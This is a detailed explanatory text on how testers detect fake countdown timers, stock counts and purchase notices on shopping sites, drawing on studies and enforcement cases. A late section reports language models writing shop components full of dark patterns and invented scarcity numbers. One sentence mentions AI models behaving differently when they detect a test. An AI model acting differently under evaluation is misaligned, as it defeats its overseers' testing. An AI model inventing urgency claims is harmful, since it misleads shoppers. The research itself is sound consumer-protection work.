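A large study should be careful with single extensions. Under the same assumption, if all 393 timers in the 2019 study had been honest and each had run out once, about 79 shops would have extended their offers anyway, and the criteria would have classed those timers as deceptive. Daily timers are much safer to judge because the chance of an honest shop extending five times in a row would be about 1 in 3,000.

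This calculation treats each extension as a separate decision, which is often wrong. Five extensions during one slow week may all have the same cause. A faulty timer program could restart the clock every night without anyone at the shop choosing to. Extensions spread over months are therefore stronger evidence than the same number within a few days.

Emma Sleep, for example, advertised its headline discounts in Britain as limited-time offers but ran them continuously from January to October 2022 and again from December 2022 to March 2024, according to the law firm Bristows' *Wake‑up call for Emma Sleep*. A slow week or a broken payment page can't explain a discount that lasts for most of two years. Emma Sleep admitted breaching consumer law in a settlement with the CMA.

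When a sale first overruns, the manager may sincerely have expected it to end on time. After ten overruns, the manager knows that the shop's deadlines usually don't hold, and can no longer honestly tell customers to expect the next one to. Similarly, a faulty timer stops being an honest mistake once someone at the shop has noticed it and left it running.

A shop may honestly decide to extend a sale that was due to end on Sunday night. That explanation makes very little sense for a clock that gives every new visitor another 60 minutes, because nobody at the shop makes that decision each time someone opens the page.

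## Testing stock levels by comparing visits and sessions

Testers can't see a shop's sales or deliveries, which could explain almost any change in a stock number between two visits. They therefore look for patterns that real stock could not produce, or would produce only by an unlikely coincidence. Real stock is the same for everyone who looks at the same moment, and it falls at irregular times because customers don't buy on a timetable.

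Most shops don't reveal their exact stock levels, but occasionally one does. *The Impact of Disclosing Inventory-Scarcity Messages on Purchase Frequencies and Daily Sales* (Park, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2019) studied the American retailer Bon-Ton, which displayed "5 or less left in stock" whenever a product fell below six units. The exact number appeared only in the page's source code. The researchers recorded it for 18 months and worked out each sale from the drops. Bon-Ton had no obvious reason to fake a figure that it didn't show to customers, so the source code was a good check on the message.

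### The 2019 results

Mathur and colleagues found 632 low-stock messages, 583 of which gave a number. They visited the sites every four hours, as they had for timers. They set aside every site whose number stayed the same between visits, reasoning that an unchanging number was unlikely to indicate deception, and examined the rest by hand to find out how each site produced its number.

The team found one deceptive message on each of 17 sites. On 16 of these sites, the stock number fell on a fixed, repeating schedule. The other site, forwardrevive.com, generated a random number each time the page loaded. Eight of the 17 sites used scripts from outside companies, such as Hurrify and Booster, both popular add-ons for shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify. The other nine put the numbers into the page with their own code.

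Seventeen is under 3% of the low-stock messages, whereas the same study classed 40% of the timers as deceptive. Fake stock numbers are harder to detect than fake deadlines, so this gap doesn't show that shops are more honest about stock. A timer fails the test if the offer outlasts it, however the shop built the timer, while a fake stock number fails only if it changes during the five days and someone can then work out where it comes from.

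### Reloading the page

Random numbers are the easiest fake to catch, because the tester only has to reload the page. Suppose a site picks a number from 1 to 10 at each load, with every number equally likely. Whatever the first load shows, the second has a 1 in 10 chance of matching it. In general, the chance that k loads all agree by luck is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ agree}) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^{k-1}$$

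where N is how many different numbers the site can pick. With N = 10, that is 10% for two loads, 1% for three and 0.1% for four. A tester who reloads three times within a minute and sees the same number throughout can be fairly sure that the site isn't using this method.

A smaller range takes more reloads. Deceptive Design's *Chapter 18* describes a Shopify app whose settings page, in 2022, offered to "Generate the stock data" between 3 and 5. If an app like this drew a new number at every load, two loads would agree a third of the time, and four would agree about once in 27 tries. The tester would need eight loads to get the chance below 0.1%. (Shopify's rules forbid apps that falsify data to deceive buyers.)

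The loads should be close together because real sales can explain a fall over several hours. If the visits are far apart, only a rise is suspicious, and random numbers can easily go a few visits without rising. The chance that k random numbers never rise is

$$P(\text{no rise}) = \binom{N+k-1}{k} \Big/ N^{k}$$

If a page picks its stock number at random from 1 to 10 on each visit, the chance that the number never rises is 55% over two visits, 22% over three and 7% over four. Four quick reloads are a much stronger test than four visits spread over a day, because a rise between quick reloads is less likely to come from restocking.

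A script can also pick a random number once and store it in the visitor's browser, so that reloading shows the same number every time. The tester can detect this by opening the page in several clean browsers, because each will get its own number.

### Schedules, and which comparison exposes them

A quick reload usually won't expose a script that lowers the stock count on a schedule. Suppose each new visitor sees "Only 12 left", and the number then falls by one every five minutes, as if the product were selling. A tester can expose the script by opening the page in one browser at noon and in a clean one at 12:30. At 12:30, the older session shows 6 and the new one shows 12. The shop can't have both 6 and 12 of the same product, so at least one number is wrong. The sessions need different start times because two opened at noon would show the same count.

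Other schedules depend on the time of day and show every visitor the same number. Comparing sessions is then useless, however far apart they started, so the tester has to watch long enough to see the pattern repeat.

| How the shop produces the number | Quick reloads | Two sessions started at different times, read together | Readings over several days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw at each load | Jumps up and down | Usually differ | Rises and falls without a pattern |
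| Schedule that starts with each visitor | Same, or slightly lower | Differ | Each new session repeats the same fall |
| One schedule for the whole site | Same, or slightly lower | Agree | The same sequence comes round again |
| Fixed number that someone typed in | Same | Agree | Never changes |
| Real inventory | Usually the same | Agree, apart from delays | Irregular falls and occasional rises |

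The more regularly the stock number falls, the fewer visits a tester needs. Suppose a tester checks every four hours for a day and finds that the number has dropped by exactly one each time. If six real customers had bought at random times that day, the chance of one sale in each four-hour gap would be 6!/6⁶, or about 1.5%. The chance of this happening two days in a row would be about 1 in 4,200. Real customers buy less at night, which makes such an even spread even less likely.

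The reset at the end of the cycle is weaker evidence than the even falls. A shop might restock to 20 units every night, so a number that returns to 20 each morning could be genuine.

### Honest reasons for different numbers

Two sessions can also show different results when the shop is honest. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues ran into this problem in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, which tested whether shops showed different people different prices. Shops changed their inventory during the tests, different data centres returned different results for the same search, and some sites were running experiments on their visitors. They therefore ran one of the sessions in each comparison twice, with identical settings. Any difference between those two runs had to be noise, and the researchers looked for differences beyond that level.

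A tester can check stock levels the same way, by opening two clean browsers at noon and a third at 12:30, then reading the stock level in all three at once. If the two noon sessions agree and the later one is far off, the starting time probably explains the difference. Hannak and colleagues concede that their method gives an overall rate and can't settle the cause of any particular inconsistency, so the tester should repeat the comparison on several products and days.

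Twin sessions don't help with random numbers, since two random draws will also disagree, so the pattern of values is more useful. Many sites cache pages, which means they save a finished page and send the same copy to several visitors, so one visitor may see the stock as it was before the last sale. Caching would produce a 7 in one browser and a 6 in another, and the 7 would soon disappear, but it wouldn't make the number go from 7 to 2 to 9. Forcing the browser to fetch a fresh page removes copies saved on the tester's own machine, and most other copies expire if the tester waits.

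The displayed stock level can also depend on the customer's location. PickYourApp's *Urgency+ Low Stock Counter*, a directory listing for a Shopify app, describes an option to count stock from selected warehouses only. A shop with several warehouses might reasonably show customers in Leeds and Lyon different numbers. The tester can rule this out by using the same delivery address and internet connection for every session.

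Goods in other people's carts make stock levels harder to test. Amazon's "lightning deals" are short sales with a bar showing the percentage of stock claimed, which includes items in carts as well as purchases. Cui, Zhang and Bassamboo (2022), in *Learning from Inventory Availability Information*, moved the bar by adding deals to carts from several accounts. On a site that works this way, the remaining stock can rise without a delivery when someone abandons a cart. A tester who adds the product to a cart in one browser may also lower the number shown in the other and mistake this for a fault.

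A tester could use the effect deliberately. If putting one lamp in a cart changes "Only 3 left" to "Only 2 left" in a second browser, and removing it brings back the 3, the number very likely comes from real records. If nothing changes, the shop may not subtract items in carts from its stock count. The experiment can harm other customers, though, because it may put them under the same pressure the tester is trying to measure. Cui and colleagues found that a 10% increase in past sales led other customers to add 2.08% more to their carts in the next hour.

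Restocking can explain a stock count that rises once, or even once a week, but it can't plausibly explain one that rises every second time the page loads.

### Numbers that never change

Setting aside unchanging numbers protected honest shops from false accusations. At Bon-Ton, the average gap between sales of the same product was 4.85 days. If sales happened at random at that rate, a genuine stock number would have about a 37% chance of staying the same through all 30 visits of the 2019 crawl. The true chance was probably higher because the gaps were very uneven, with the longest lasting 356 days. Park and colleagues also studied only products that sold well enough for Bon-Ton to restock them repeatedly, so a typical product probably sold less often.

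But the simplest fake stock count also never changes. A shop can type "Only 3 left" into its page template and leave it there for years. Over five days, that message looks the same as a true one about a slow-selling lamp, and Mathur and colleagues would have counted neither as deceptive. It seems wrong to conclude from this evidence that an unchanging number is unlikely to be deceptive. Such numbers remain untested, so the 17 deceptive messages are a minimum.

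Some fake stock counts that change on a schedule could have ended up in the same group. If the crawler arrived as a new visitor each time, a count that starts at 12 for every new visitor would have shown 12 on every visit.

An invented number can also vary by product. In AppNavigator's *Step by Step review for Urgency+ Low Stock Counter* (2026), a merchant describes setting a minimum and a maximum in the app's manual mode, which then gave different products different numbers within that range. The merchant chose this mode partly because the shop didn't track stock for all its products, and was pleased that the result "looks completely natural on the storefront". This is one user's review and may be promotional. If the account is right and each product keeps its number, reloading the page and comparing sessions wouldn't reveal that the numbers are invented. The wording wouldn't reveal it either,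 since a rival app's help page, Vitals (2026), gives "Hurry! Only 3 units left in stock!" as an example of a message based on the shop's real inventory.

A tester can sometimes check a fixed stock number by trying to buy more than that. SellerLabs' *Prevent Competitors From Spying on Your Amazon Sales Velocity Using the Max* explains how Amazon sellers check one another's stock this way. A seller puts a rival's product in the cart and changes the quantity to 999. If the rival has fewer, Amazon displays how many are available. If a page shows "Only 3 left" and the cart shows 40 available, the message is almost certainly false.

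A cart test that agrees with a stock claim is weaker evidence than one that contradicts it. According to Emplicit's *Track Competitor Stock Levels on Amazon*, sellers can limit how many units one customer may order. A shop with 500 lamps and a limit of three per customer would refuse a fourth, which would seem to confirm a fake "Only 3 left". On other sites, a cart may accept any quantity because the shop checks stock only at payment or takes orders for goods it hasn't received yet. A tester should also empty the cart straight away, since one seller, according to Emplicit, ended up with nearly $30,000 worth of other people's stock in his cart.

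None of these comparisons can test the 49 messages that give no number, because "low stock" shows no quantity that could change between visits. Deceptive Design describes an app that shows "Low in stock!" when inventory falls below a level the merchant chooses. The app reads the real inventory, but its settings page suggests entering a very large number to make the alert appear on every product. Checking many products in the shop would expose this trick, while repeated visits to a single product page would not.

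### "You just missed it"

The page for a sold-out product shows the true stock count, which is zero. This makes the "You just missed it" pop-up on 6pm.com easier to test than "Only 3 left", because the tester only has to find the product sold out on two visits a couple of days apart.

The shop could reply that a few pairs of shoes came back just before the second visit and sold within the hour, which a crawler visiting every four hours could miss. That explanation might be believable for one popular shoe, but 6pm.com showed the pop-up for every sold-out product. It also showed "Only X left" on nearly everything in stock. This is less conclusive, because a shop selling the last pairs of many different shoes could truthfully show that message on most of its pages.

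### One room left

Hotel booking sites are unusual because visitors can often count the stock. *Travel websites mislead by falsely declaring few rooms remain*, an investigation by the American consumer organisation Checkbook, covers 80 searches on eight sites. On Agoda, a Las Vegas hotel was labelled "ONLY 1 LEFT". The researchers clicked through and found that the label applied to a single room type, an accessible studio with a roll-in shower. Three other room types cost the same, and at least 19 rooms were available at that rate.

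The consumer group Which? checked ten "1 room left" claims on Booking.com for *Booking.com still misleading holidaymakers with '1 room left' claims* (2019) and found that five gave an inaccurate picture of availability. In a London example, the one remaining room was an accessible double at £232, but the booking page listed ten near-identical doubles at £226 further down, and the hotel had 34 rooms free that night. Booking.com replied that it had worked hard to implement the changes it had agreed with the CMA, whose investigation, *Online hotel booking*, covered claims about how many rooms were left.

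These checks need only one visit, because the site's own booking page contradicts the impression its search results give. Whether that makes the claim false depends on what the number counts. The Las Vegas label was accurate for one type of room, but an Orbitz listing for a Los Angeles hotel was false as worded. It claimed that three rooms were left at $211, and Checkbook found that the booking page offered twelve at that price, split between two nearly identical room types.

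Checkbook repeated its searches one week and three weeks after the first round. Even where the low room counts were real, the shortages lasted for weeks, and neither availability nor prices got worse. This undermines the advice to hurry, but the counts may still be accurate, because a site could have one accessible studio that nobody books for three weeks.

A count limited to one price can still help a traveller decide when to buy. Courty and Ozel (2019), in *The value of online scarcity signals*, examined Expedia's messages about remaining plane seats, which carry information about how many are left at the posted price.

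Some booking sites later agreed to make clearer which rooms their counts cover. Iceland's Consumer Agency (2019) reported that Booking.com had committed to explaining that "last room available!" refers only to rooms offered on its own platform. After the CMA's investigation, Which? found Agoda using the wording "We only have 1 left at this price". With that wording, the Las Vegas label would have been false because at least 19 rooms cost the same, while the London claim would have been true because the ten similar rooms were £6 cheaper.

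## Tracing activity notices to the code that produces them

Activity notices make claims about a shop's other customers, whom shoppers can't observe for themselves. Mathur and colleagues give the example "Abigail from Michigan just bought a new stereo system." This notice is true if someone of that name and place bought the stereo a short time ago, but a visitor can see neither Abigail nor her order. Returning later works well for checking timers but doesn't help much here, because the purchase would already be over and tomorrow's page may look the same whether or not it took place.

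Observation alone can provide hints. If Abigail "just bought" the same stereo on Monday and again on Thursday, the shop is probably replaying a fixed list. A tester can also open the page in ten more browsers and see whether "12 people are viewing this" rises to 22. If it stays at 12, the shop may not be counting anyone, or it may count ten browsers on one internet connection as one person. A tester can get a much firmer answer by tracing the code, which means finding the script or server response that produced a message and reading it to see how the message was generated.

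### Thirty-eight people looking at a flight

In 2019 the security researcher Ophir Harpaz was looking for a flight to London on the travel site OneTravel when she saw the notice "38 people are looking at this flight". BBC's *How ‘dark patterns’ influence travel bookings* (2019) recounts that she opened her browser's "inspect" function, which shows the code behind any part of a page. Boing Boing (2019) reports that her first clue was the notice's label in the code, "view_notification_random". The page's scripts generated the number at random, between 28 and 45.

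A script like this needs only three lines. The following one is invented, but it uses OneTravel's range:

```javascript
const n = 28 + Math.floor(Math.random() * 18);
const notice = document.querySelector("#viewers");
notice.textContent = n + " people are looking at this flight";
```

The first line picks a random whole number from 28 to 45 and calls it n. It does this by drawing a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplying it by 18, rounding down to get a whole number from 0 to 17, and adding 28. The second line finds the place on the page labelled *viewers*, and the third writes n there, followed by the words *people are looking at this flight*. None of the three lines counts anyone or fetches a count from elsewhere.

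An honest script could keep the last two lines and get n from the shop's server in the first. A person reading the code therefore needs to find out where n comes from. If it comes from the server, an outsider usually can't trace it further.

A script that contains the word "random" may still produce real notices. A shop might use a random number to choose which of today's real orders to announce, or how many seconds to wait between pop-ups. Harpaz's label would have suited such a script too, and only reading the rest of the code settled the matter. Some code on a page never runs, and a script might use a random number only when the server fails to respond, so a tester should watch which lines produce the notice. Many sites also compress their scripts, which can shorten a revealing name to a single letter.

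The New York Attorney General later investigated Fareportal, the company that runs OneTravel, and reached a $2.6 million settlement with it. *Holding Purveyors of “Dark Patterns” for Online Travel Bookings Accountable* (2022), a post from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, describes the findings, including the random number between 28 and 45. According to Advertising Law Updates' *NYAG Settles With Online Travel Agency Over Use of "Dark Patterns"*, the Attorney General said that Fareportal also used random numbers for how many customers had bought travel insurance and what percentage of passengers had upgraded their seats.

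Fareportal based some of its other figures on the customer's search rather than generating them randomly. For its top two flight results, it added one to the number of tickets the customer had searched for. Someone looking for one ticket saw "Only 2 tickets left", and someone looking for two saw "Only 3 tickets left". A tester could have exposed this without reading any code by running both searches in a row.

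The false count of people "viewing" hotels in Fareportal's mobile apps was harder to detect. The apps took the nightly rate of the fifth hotel in the search results and subtracted the cents from the dollars, so a rate of $255.63 gave 255 − 63 = 192 viewers. A rate of $255.99 would have given 156 viewers, and one cent more would have given 256. Repeating the search would have given the same number as long as the rate and the order of the hotels stayed the same, so a tester who compared two sessions might well have taken it for a real count.

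### Twenty-nine notices out of 313

Mathur and colleagues read the page source of every shop in their study that displayed activity notices. They set aside notices that the shop's server had generated and classed the rest as deceptive if the content, including any names, places or counts, was "falsely generated" or misleading. A notice could therefore be classed as deceptive because of how the shop had produced it, whereas a timer could not.

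They found that 29 of the 313 notices (9%), spread across 20 sites, were deceptive. Most of these sites generated the notices at random, for example by picking a random number of people "currently viewing" a product. Others stored fixed notices in the code, so they never changed. The 9% is a minimum because it counts every notice that came from a server as not deceptive. The researchers don't say how many notices came from servers, so the share of deceptive notices among those they could check is unknown.

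The second-hand clothing site thredup.com combined made-up names and places with a fixed list of products, which it always presented as having just sold. Some of the products may really have sold at some point, because the researchers mention that the site used the same wording for old purchases. Even if they had, the notices invented the buyer's name and wrongly described the sale as recent.

A list of buyers in the page source isn't enough to show that notices are fake, because an honest shop's server could also put its latest orders there. The tester needs to check the page again later. If the same forty buyers are still there after a week, each having bought something "3 minutes ago", the list is fixed. A notice about a real sale can also include a made-up detail. If a shop changes Abigail's name to protect her privacy, its notice could count as deceptive under the 2019 criteria.

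### Ungrounded claims

OneTravel's code showed that the notice of 38 people looking at a flight was an ungrounded claim, because the script took no input from anyone looking at the flight. The number could still have been right by coincidence. Harpaz allowed for this when she told the BBC that the notice held no truth unless 38 people really were looking.

The chance of such a number being right is easy to work out. Let V be the real number of people looking at the flight. The script picks each of its 18 numbers equally often, whatever V is, so

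$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_{k=28}^{45} P(V=k)\cdot\frac{1}{18} = \frac{P(28 \le V \le 45)}{18} \le \frac{1}{18}$$

The notice therefore gives the exact number at most one time in 18, however busy the site is, and never when nobody else is looking. But many people would accept "38 people are looking" as true when 50 are. On that looser reading, the notice is always true when at least 45 people are looking at the flight and always false when fewer than 28 are. The script is the same in both cases, so an investigator can't tell from the script alone whether a particular visitor saw a true statement.

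Code tracing can establish more than a visit after a deadline, which tests one timer on one occasion. If a script generates activity notices from random numbers, the notices are ungrounded every time it runs, so the tester doesn't need to catch a particular one being false.

To decide whether a claim is grounded, a tester can ask if the message would change when the facts changed and everything else stayed the same. For a viewer count, the tester can ask whether the number would fall if every other visitor left the page.

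| Where the viewer count comes from | If every other visitor left | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| A live count of open pages | It would fall at once | Yes |
| A count that the shop saves and reuses for ten minutes | It would fall within ten minutes | Yes |
| A count of one visitor in ten, multiplied by ten | It would fall | Yes |
| A real count from last year, typed into the page | It would stay the same | No |
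| The dollars minus the cents of a hotel's price | It would stay the same | No |
| A random number from 28 to 45 | It would keep varying between 28 and 45 | No |

A grounded claim can still be inaccurate. Suppose a busy shop saves effort by counting each visitor with a one in ten chance and multiplying the total by ten. If 37 people are looking at a product, the shop might count two of them and display 20, or count five and display 50. On average, this estimate would miss the true figure by about 15, while a random number from 28 to 45 would miss it by only 4.5, because 37 is close to the middle of that range. But once everyone has left, the estimate drops to zero and the random number is still at least 28.

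A saved count can also be false even though it is based on real activity. If the shop counts 14 viewers at noon and reuses the number until 12:10, a visitor at 12:08 may see "14 people are viewing this" when only nine remain. The number stays out of date only until the shop counts again at 12:10. How old a saved count can acceptably be depends on the notice's wording. A day-old figure is fine for "bought 200 times this month" but useless for "viewing right now".

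A fixed list of buyers, like a saved count, never updates. Perhaps Abigail did buy a stereo once, and someone copied the notice into the page. Even then, the page would still say "just bought" if the shop sold no stereos for a year. It seems right to call that claim ungrounded, because the message doesn't depend on how recent the sale was.

Fareportal's apps are a harder case. They displayed a percentage of hotel rooms already "reserved", which Princeton's CITP calls "pure fiction". The number depended on the check-in date. Customers saw 41% to 70% if the date was 16 to 30 days away, and 81% to 99% if it was less than seven days away. Hotels do tend to fill up as the date approaches, so some of these figures may have been close to the truth. If Fareportal had worked out the ranges from past bookings, it could honestly have told customers how full hotels usually are at that stage, but not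 what percentage of rooms was reserved on their own dates.

### Finding out who supplied a notice

Many shops install a plugin or add another company's script to their pages instead of writing their own notices. That company is hard to identify because several scripts may alter the same page, and browsers don't normally record which script made which change. Mathur and colleagues got around this in two ways.

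The first way was to search the HAR file, the log of everything the shop's page sent and received. If a notice read "Jane from Washington, DC just purchased this product", the researchers searched the log for "Jane" and "Washington, DC" together. When another company's server had sent the notice, the log contained both terms in that server's response, along with the server's address. The researchers then identified the company using the public register of web addresses, its website and search engines.

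This search didn't work for notices such as "This product was added to cart 10 times in the last day", which contain no name or place. For these, and for other notices where the search had found nothing, the researchers visited the shop and used a breakpoint in Google's Chrome browser. A tester selects the part of the page where the notice appears and tells the browser to pause when that part changes. When a script tries to insert the notice, the browser freezes the page and shows the line of code that was running, so the tester can see which script contains that line and where the script came from.

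The researchers found 22 suppliers. They then searched the logs of all the shops in the study for the suppliers' web addresses and found at least one address at 1,066 shops, about 9%. They had found activity notices at only 264 shops, so a supplier's code on a page doesn't show that the shop displays notices, let alone fake ones. Twelve of the suppliers also offered urgency or scarcity messages, and some sold a wider range of marketing tools.

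Two suppliers openly advertised fake orders. Boost had a web page titled "Fake it till you make it", and the Woocommerce Notification plugin was marketed as a way to "create fake orders of the selected products". But the researchers found Boost on only one shop in the study and Woocommerce Notification on ten. The most common supplier was Beeketing, on 406 shops. Its Sales Pop plugin let shops enter made-up sales, which it then announced to visitors.

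Finding the supplier doesn't settle whether a notice is real. Nudgify, a rival supplier, says that Sales Pop did not distinguish between "Sync" notices and "Custom" ones. If Sync notices came from real orders and Custom notices from whatever the shop had typed in, an outsider who traced the notice about Abigail to Beeketing would know who had sent it, but not whether she existed.

### What became of the suppliers

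Shopify temporarily removed Sales Pop from its app store, which Mathur and colleagues describe as part of a crackdown on deceptive practices. Nudgify, which dates the removal to January 2019, says Shopify instead cited a series of technical malfunctions, including one during the Black Friday weekend of 2018.

Shopify then cut Beeketing off altogether on 27 August 2019. *Beeketing vs Shopify*, by the app company Avada, quotes Shopify's statement, which cited several violations of its partner agreement, including inadequate support for merchants and "abuse of our marketing tools". The quoted statement doesn't mention fake notices, so the ban is weak evidence that Shopify was punishing Beeketing for them. Beeketing renamed itself OpenCommerce Group and started its own platform for online shops, as it announced in ShopBase's *Beeketing Statement on Shopify Partnership*.

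Shopify's ban on falsified data now names "false purchase notifications" as an example. Shopify's *Section 1. Policy* adds instructions to check an app's code for anything that generates fake or random sales data, and to verify that sales pop-ups use the shop's real records. An app can fail this test because of where its data comes from, without anyone having to prove that a particular purchase never happened.

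This kind of check can also cover more than an outsider's, because someone with the app's full code can read the parts that run on a server. *New app submission experience in the Partner Dashboard* describes an AI tool that Shopify introduced in April 2026, which compares an app with the store's requirements. Developers run the tool on their own apps before submitting them, so it is better suited to catching careless developers than dishonest ones.

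Even a thorough reading of the app's code could miss some fake notices. If a merchant entered invented orders into the shop's own records, an app that accurately reported those records would announce sales that never happened.

Purchase pop-ups are still easy to buy. *The best sales pop apps for Shopify* (2026), a blog post by Humox, which sells a related product, compared eight apps for them in July 2026. At least one supplier now advertises its honesty. AppNavigator's *SalesPop* listing promises notices "from real orders, carts and reviews" and adds "No fakes". That is only the supplier's own advertising, and a 2026 review in which a merchant praised invented stock numbers suggests that Shopify's rules haven't removed every tool for making figures up.

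### Shop pages written by language models

An invented count can now also come from a language model that writes part of a shop's page. For *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write 15 common shop components, such as a deal banner, a shopping cart and a search panel. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken. A third of the prompts included business goals such as maximising sales, a third included usability principles, and the rest included neither. Each model wrote every component six times under each set of instructions, for a total of 1,080.

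Four people with a background in interaction design looked for dark patterns in the results, and the researchers kept only the patterns that at least two of the four agreed on. Of the components, 55.8% contained at least one dark pattern. The figure was still 52.5% when the prompt gave neither business goals nor usability principles. All 72 deal banners contained at least one dark pattern.

These totals don't measure false urgency or scarcity. The most common problems were colours that pushed users towards a button and missing information, such as a sign-up form with no privacy policy. One model's written explanation for using red was that it would "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales". A red button may hurry a customer, but its colour isn't a claim that anyone could check against the shop's stock.

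The researchers class urgency, scarcity and activity messages as social engineering, a category that accounted for 149 instances, or 14%, of the dark patterns they found. Of these, 47 used guilt or fear of loss, particularly to stop people cancelling a membership. When the researchers sorted the 2019 crawl's findings into the same categories, social engineering made up 91%. Shops designed by people also used more varied urgency messages than the models' components did. The components rarely mentioned what other shoppers were doing, which suggests that the models did not often invent customers like Abigail.

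The design of the study partly explains this. The researchers asked for no JavaScript, so no component could contain a script like the three-line example or a clock that counted down. They also asked for isolated parts, and suggest that some persuasive messages are more likely to appear when a model writes a whole page. They cite an earlier study by Krauß and colleagues, in which 20 participants used ChatGPT to make whole product or checkout pages. Every page contained at least one dark pattern, and many claimed that other customers had endorsed the product. The instructions were to make pages that would increase purchases or newsletter sign-ups, with no request for deception.

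Chen and colleagues prompted the models to make each component resemble one from a real shop and not to use general placeholder text. There was no shop, so the models had no customers, stock or deadlines to describe, and a model that wrote "Only 3 left" had to make up the number. That would be harmless in a draft if the developer replaced the number with a real stock count before publishing. A developer who copied the code without reading it would publish an ungrounded claim that nobody at the shop had decided to make.

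Code tracing would expose that claim quickly, because the 3 would appear in the page source as ordinary text. But the tester could no longer assume that someone had typed it in to deceive customers, because a fake number left over from a generated draft looks the same in the code as one a merchant chose on purpose.

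## What an outside observer cannot check

In their 2019 tests, Mathur and colleagues classed 40% of countdown timers as deceptive, but only 9% of activity notices and 3% of low-stock messages. These percentages depend on how easy each kind of message is to check as well as how often it is false, and the researchers left many messages untested.

| Kind of message | Found | Classed as deceptive | Rate | Left untested |
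|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timers | 393 | 157 | 40% | Timers that ran out after the five days of monitoring |
| Activity notices | 313 | 29 | 9% | All notices that came from a server |
| Low-stock messages | 632 | 17 | 3% | All numbers that never changed, and the 49 messages with no number |

Each rate is a share of all the messages found, tested or not. The study doesn't report how many went untested, but invented figures show how much they could matter. If 240 of the 313 notices came from servers, the 29 deceptive ones would be 40% of the other 73. If 540 of the 583 numbered stock messages never changed, the 17 deceptive ones would also be 40% of the other 43. All three kinds of message would then have about the same rate of deception.

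A short equation separates how often messages are false from how often a tester catches them:

$$d = f s + (1-f)\,a$$

Here d is the share of messages that a tester classes as deceptive, f is the share that are false, s is the share of false messages that the tester catches, and a is the share of honest messages that the tester wrongly classes as deceptive. If a were zero and half of the messages of every kind were false, the 2019 tests would have caught 80% of the false timers, 19% of the false notices and 5% of the false stock messages. Those shares are believable, given how much the researchers set aside. But the published rates are equally consistent with shops lying mostly about deadlines.

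The three kinds of message account for 203 of the 234 deceptive instances the study reports, and Mathur and colleagues don't itemise the other 31. Their classification treats several other patterns as deceptive at least some of the time, including hidden subscriptions (14 instances), hidden costs (5) and customer testimonials of uncertain origin (12). Those three add up to 31, but so do other combinations, so we can't tell from the totals which patterns make up the difference. At least six of the 183 deceptive sites must have had only these other kinds of pattern, because the timers, notices and stock messages cover 177 sites at most.

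### False alarms and misses

A tester can raise a false alarm by calling an honest claim false, or miss a claim that is false. Many choices in a test make one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common.

| Choice | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside notices that came from a server | Fewer | More |
| Set aside stock numbers that never changed | Fewer | More |
| Condemn a timer after one overrun instead of two | More | Fewer |
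| Treat a slightly higher price as the same offer | More | Fewer |
| Watch stock numbers for thirty days instead of five | About the same | Fewer |

If honest shops extend one sale in five, as in the earlier example, a tester who judges a timer false after one overrun would be wrong about 20% of honest timers. Under the same assumptions, waiting for a second overrun would cut this to 4%, but the tester would then miss every false timer that runs out only once during the monitoring. Monitoring for longer would catch more of these.

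The equation also shows that the 2019 rate for timers is more informative than the rate for stock messages. If the researchers caught 80% of false timers and made no false alarms, half of all timers were false. If they also wrongly flagged 20% of the genuine timers, a third were false, which is still a large share. The estimate for stock messages varies far more, even assuming no false alarms. If the researchers caught half of the false messages, about 5% of all stock messages were false, but if they caught one in twenty, 54% were. The 3% rate is therefore weak evidence of how honest shops are about stock.

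Narrowing that range would require a trial on messages already known to be true or false. Mathur and colleagues measured how often their crawler found product pages and reached the checkout, but they give no comparable figures for their tests of deception. A team could build a few dozen practice shops with a mixture of real and invented stock numbers, then have someone who doesn't know which numbers are invented run the tests. The result would depend on how closely the practice shops resembled real ones.

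How much each error matters depends on how the warnings are used. Mathur and colleagues suggest a browser extension that would put a red warning icon next to dark patterns, and a public website that would score shops. Suppose such an extension tried to flag only false messages, and it caught 90% of them but also flagged 5% of true ones. If 100 out of 1,000 messages were false, it would raise 90 correct warnings and 45 wrong ones. If only 30 were false, it would raise 27 correct warnings and about 49 wrong ones, so nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. A regulator that reads the code before acting can use such a tool to decide where to look, but a shopper who sees the icon will probably believe it.

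### Shops that expect a test

The 2019 team may have benefited from surprise, because nobody had run a crawl like it on thousands of shops and a shop had little reason to prepare for one. Once shops know how testers work, they can change how they produce their messages without making them more truthful.

The simplest way for shops to avoid detection is to generate the invented numbers on the server, and the 2019 method would have set those notices aside. A lower detection rate is therefore weak evidence of progress. If a new crawl found that only 2% of activity notices were deceptive, shops might have stopped inventing customers, or they might have started inventing them on the server.

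Testers could still compare the numbers shown across visits and sessions, but that only catches invented numbers that behave differently from real ones. A careful shop could have its server show everyone the same number and change it at believable intervals. Fake timers are harder to disguise this way, because testers can check whether the discount ends when the timer does.

Shops can also tailor messages to each visitor. If every customer gets a different price and deadline, differences between two sessions prove very little, and no tester can see what the other customers saw. Collecting reports from many real shoppers is one answer. Mathur and colleagues suggest adding users' submissions to their browser extension, which would also show how a shop treats people who aren't testing it.

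A shop can also treat automated visitors differently. The 2019 crawls ran on two computers on Princeton's campus, so a shop could have recognised the university's internet addresses or noticed the same visitor returning every four hours. Automated browsers can also normally be identified by a setting that scripts on the page can read. Many sites have honest reasons to look for these signs, such as stopping bots from buying up concert tickets. But a site that hides its pop-ups from suspected bots, for whatever reason, will look more honest in a crawl than it does to customers. AI models that behave differently when they detect signs of a test create a similar problem for their testers.

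When a shop shows crawlers different pages from the ones its customers see, the result is mostly missed false claims, since the shop has little to gain from showing a false message only to crawlers. A tester can estimate how common this is by visiting a random sample of the sites by hand, from an ordinary home connection, and comparing the pages with the crawler's. If all 50 sites in a sample match, it is unlikely that more than about 6% of the sites treat crawlers differently, because at that rate all 50 would match less than 5% of the time. The tester needs to visit at about the same time as the crawler, or ordinary changes to the pages will look like special treatment.

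### Asking the shop for its records

The shop usually has the information that the tester lacks. Besides the price history, its order log would show whether twelve people bought a lamp today, and its stock system would show how many lamps were left at noon. Internal records can also reveal plans, such as James Lane's advance decision to extend its sale.

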